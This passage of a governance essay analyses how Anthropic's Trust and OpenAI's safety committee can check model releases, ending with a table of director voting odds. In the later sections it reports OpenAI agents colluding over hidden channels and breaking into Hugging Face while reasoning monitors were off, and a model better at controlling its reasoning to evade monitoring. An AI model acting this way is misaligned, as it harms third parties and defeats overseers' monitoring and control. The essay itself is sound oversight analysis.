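In the special case in the table, the trustees have their own veto. Both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. In this kind of argument, executives justify the decision by comparing Anthropic with its competitors. For example, if a new model could help criminals break into hospitals' computers, but a rival already sells one that is just as dangerous, executives might argue that releasing Anthropic's model would add little harm.

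If the executives argue instead that their safeguards make the model safe enough in absolute terms, they can decide alone. Whether the same model needs the trustees' consent could therefore depend on how the executives defend it. The policy has no separate procedure for settling which argument played the major role. It leaves judgment calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so an employee may decide whether the Trust gets a vote.

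*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the trigger in the February 2026 version as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk. The wording matters because a comparison with competitors could easily play some part in a decision without playing a major one.

This veto is also less secure than one in a charter, because Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent. The Trust's best protection for the veto is therefore its majority of board seats. If one of its directors sides with the executives, the board could remove the veto over the trustees' objections. If a seat is empty, the vote could tie at three to three, and the veto would survive unless the chief executive can still break ties, as he could before the public offering.

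Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report without waiting for executives. Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, who must understand tests for dangerous abilities and have no financial interest in the company. These reviewers could make up for some of the trustees' lack of technical expertise.

An outside review will usually come too late to affect the first decision. Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could arrive 37 days after directors got the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

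### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model, add safeguards or do more research. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The same executive can accept or reject the group's advice, or decide without it.

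The group of safety experts who advise the chief executive may still influence decisions, because overruling them leaves a record that directors can ask to see. But the members depend on the chief executive for their positions. The board and the Foundation's safety committee are the main checks on the chief executive.

The framework lets the board reverse a decision or order a different one, but OpenAI wrote this rule before its 2025 restructuring. There are now two boards, and the committee that the framework places under "the Board" belongs to the Foundation. The committee's power to halt a release comes from the later agreement with California. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that, 17 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI had still not updated it to reflect any of these changes.

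OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with AI laws in California and the European Union, and it can face penalties in California for breaking it. The new document refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who approves a release. Executives must present major changes to the Foundation's safety committee "for oversight", which does not clearly give the committee a right to reject them. Besides the boards of OpenAI Group and the Foundation, the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees risks for European purposes.

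OpenAI's policy on responding to competitors differs from Anthropic's. If a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework does not require the board or the committee to approve the change.

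The committee's membership also limits its independence. In November 2025 it had four members, and all except its chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, according to Fortune (2025). If those three stayed when Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, two of the committee's five members are now from outside the company's board. Those two would need the vote of one member who sits on the board to win a majority.

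### The record in 2025 and 2026

Kolter has given the clearest evidence that a mission body affected the timing of a model's release. In November 2025 he declined to tell Fortune whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he testified in court that it had formally requested two delays. The public learned this only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over something else. A committee can therefore use its power without outsiders knowing, so the absence of public reports is poor evidence that directors had no part in a decision.

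With that in mind, the table lists the main events and what the companies have disclosed about the part played by directors or trustees.

| Event | Disclosed part of the board or mission body |
|---|---|
| OpenAI delays two models, before May 2026 | The safety committee formally requested the delays |
| Anthropic rewrites its safety policy, February 2026 | Not mentioned in the policy's public log |
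| Anthropic gives the Trust new review powers, April 2026 | The log does not identify who proposed them |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | The committee oversees the investigation, but its part beforehand is unknown |
| OpenAI pauses some training and then releases GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Not mentioned in OpenAI's four main announcements |
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026 | None that Anthropic appears to have disclosed |

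Anthropic's February rewrite was probably the most important change to either company's safety policy in this period. The old version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one keeps a narrower set of commitments that Anthropic will follow on its own and turns the rest into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. That is a serious argument, but the new policy lets the company go ahead in some cases where the old one would have required it to stop.

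Under the current rules, the board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy versions does not include the directors' votes on the rewrite or the trustees' views of it. The Trust's appointees became a board majority on April 14, after the rewrite, and the Trust gained its new review powers on April 29. The timing suggests that the majority helped the Trust gain those powers, but the trustees could have negotiated them without a majority, or executives could have offered them.

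The Pentagon dispute was about how customers use a model rather than when to release it. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A board would normally discuss refusing a government's terms when the consequences are this serious. But without an account of a vote, it is unclear whether the Trust's directors made Anthropic firmer or whether its founders would have done the same with any board.

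### How OpenAI slowed down for Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra raise a similar problem. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

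After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run and required much more monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28. On September 1 the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

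OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better than its predecessor at respecting safety limits, but also better at controlling its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate was responsible for weighing the improvement against the loss, and the committee had the power to halt the release.

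Then, in late September, OpenAI chose not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. These episodes show that OpenAI will sometimes delay a release for safety, but not whether the committee pushed for the delays or whether executives acted on their own or because they expected the committee to object.

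OpenAI's 2025 framework did not set out detailed safeguards for models at the Critical level, so the company had expected to update it before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for choosing Astra's safeguards as the need arose. Directors had no agreed standard for judging the release.

OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary of news reports. Other teams may do the work equally well, but a reorganization like this can change what directors learn about a model even if the board's seats stay the same.

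### Why directors may not follow the body that chose them

The first reason is that directors owe their legal duties to the whole company, not to whoever elected them. A director elected by the Trust could therefore lawfully vote for a release that all the trustees opposed. The Trust could later replace that director, but the vote would still count.

Directors also depend on executives for information, which the executives sometimes lack. Before the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Staff noticed agents talking to each other in May but did not understand what it meant. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and that Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then. OpenAI was not running its monitors for the models' written reasoning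 on those tests. Even a board of safety experts would have struggled to act on a danger that the company had missed.

Personal ties are harder to measure. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from being related to, romantically involved with, or living with anyone at the company, evidently because it thinks such ties can affect judgment. The same rule would disqualify Daniela Amodei from reviewing her brother's decisions, yet she sits on the board that supervises him. The rule doesn't cover friendship, though a director may find it just as hard to vote against a friend. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

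Directors' expertise also matters. The Trust's appointees have included former or current leaders of Netflix, Novartis and Microsoft's finance department. They know how to run large organizations and question a budget, but they are less able to dispute a technical claim that a model cannot hide its abilities during a test. They may therefore defer to the executives when the trustees most need them to judge independently.

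Finally, directors may expect staff or investors to leave if they choose caution, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Competition adds to this pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals without it. The company's safety policy treats the same ability as a serious danger. A director who voted to slow that work would be challenging the company's main strategy and would need to be very confident.

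### How often do nominated directors break ranks?

Studies of who sits on boards can't fully show how directors use their seats. Ewens and Malenko's data on startups, for example, records who held each seat but not how anyone voted, so they had to assume which directors were loyal to investors.

Novo Nordisk is a more direct example. Its foundation had enough votes to choose every director elected by shareholders, but those directors still resisted the changes it wanted in 2025. Its votes let it replace most of them. One dispute can't show how often directors resist a shareholder with that much control, and they may resist losing their own seats more strongly than they would resist a safety decision.

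Even rare disagreement between the trustees and the directors they elect matters at Anthropic. Suppose the trustees want a delay and the three directors whom the Trust does not elect oppose it. The delay needs four votes out of seven, so all four of the Trust's directors must support it. If each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing with the trustees, the delay would pass only about 66% of the time.

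| Chance that each Trust director agrees | Trust elects 4 of 7 | Trust elects 5 of 7 | Trust elects 6 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 66% | 92% | 98% |
| 80% | 41% | 74% | 90% |

With four seats, the Trust needs all four of its directors to vote its way. If each does so 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A fifth seat would raise the chance of success to about 92%, because the Trust could then lose one vote and still win.

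Real directors discuss decisions and influence each other, so their votes are not independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken report, a fifth or sixth seat may add almost nothing. If they persuade each other to support the trustees, four seats may be enough more often than the table suggests. One of the other three directors might also vote for the delay, but if all three oppose it, a single defection or absence among the Trust's four directors would block it.

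### Is the Trust a safety body?

Most of the Trust's appointments support Mowshowitz's view that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. It has mostly chosen capable directors with experience of large organizations, as any careful shareholder would at a company that sold medicines or software.

Anthropic always described the Trust's role as broader than safety. When it introduced the Trust in 2023, it described trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and wanted them to be independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Under that description, a trustee who understands governments or economics may be as useful as one who understands AI models. The public also has an interest in a well-run company, and poor management could cause an accident.

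But the original list put AI safety first, and the two original trustees who had left by April 2024 both had expertise in AI safety or AI policy. It is hard to see how a body can balance the public's interests in a decision about a dangerous model without someone who can judge the danger. The Trust has gained formal powers related to safety even as its membership has moved away from safety expertise. Since April 2026 it has had a right to safety briefings and a say over outside reviewers, which an ordinary corporate governance body would have little reason to want.

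These powers let the trustees hire the expertise they lack, but they still have to decide when to do so. A trustee with a background in AI safety would be more likely to notice that a reassuring report had left out an important test, and to ask for a review before executives committed the company to a release.
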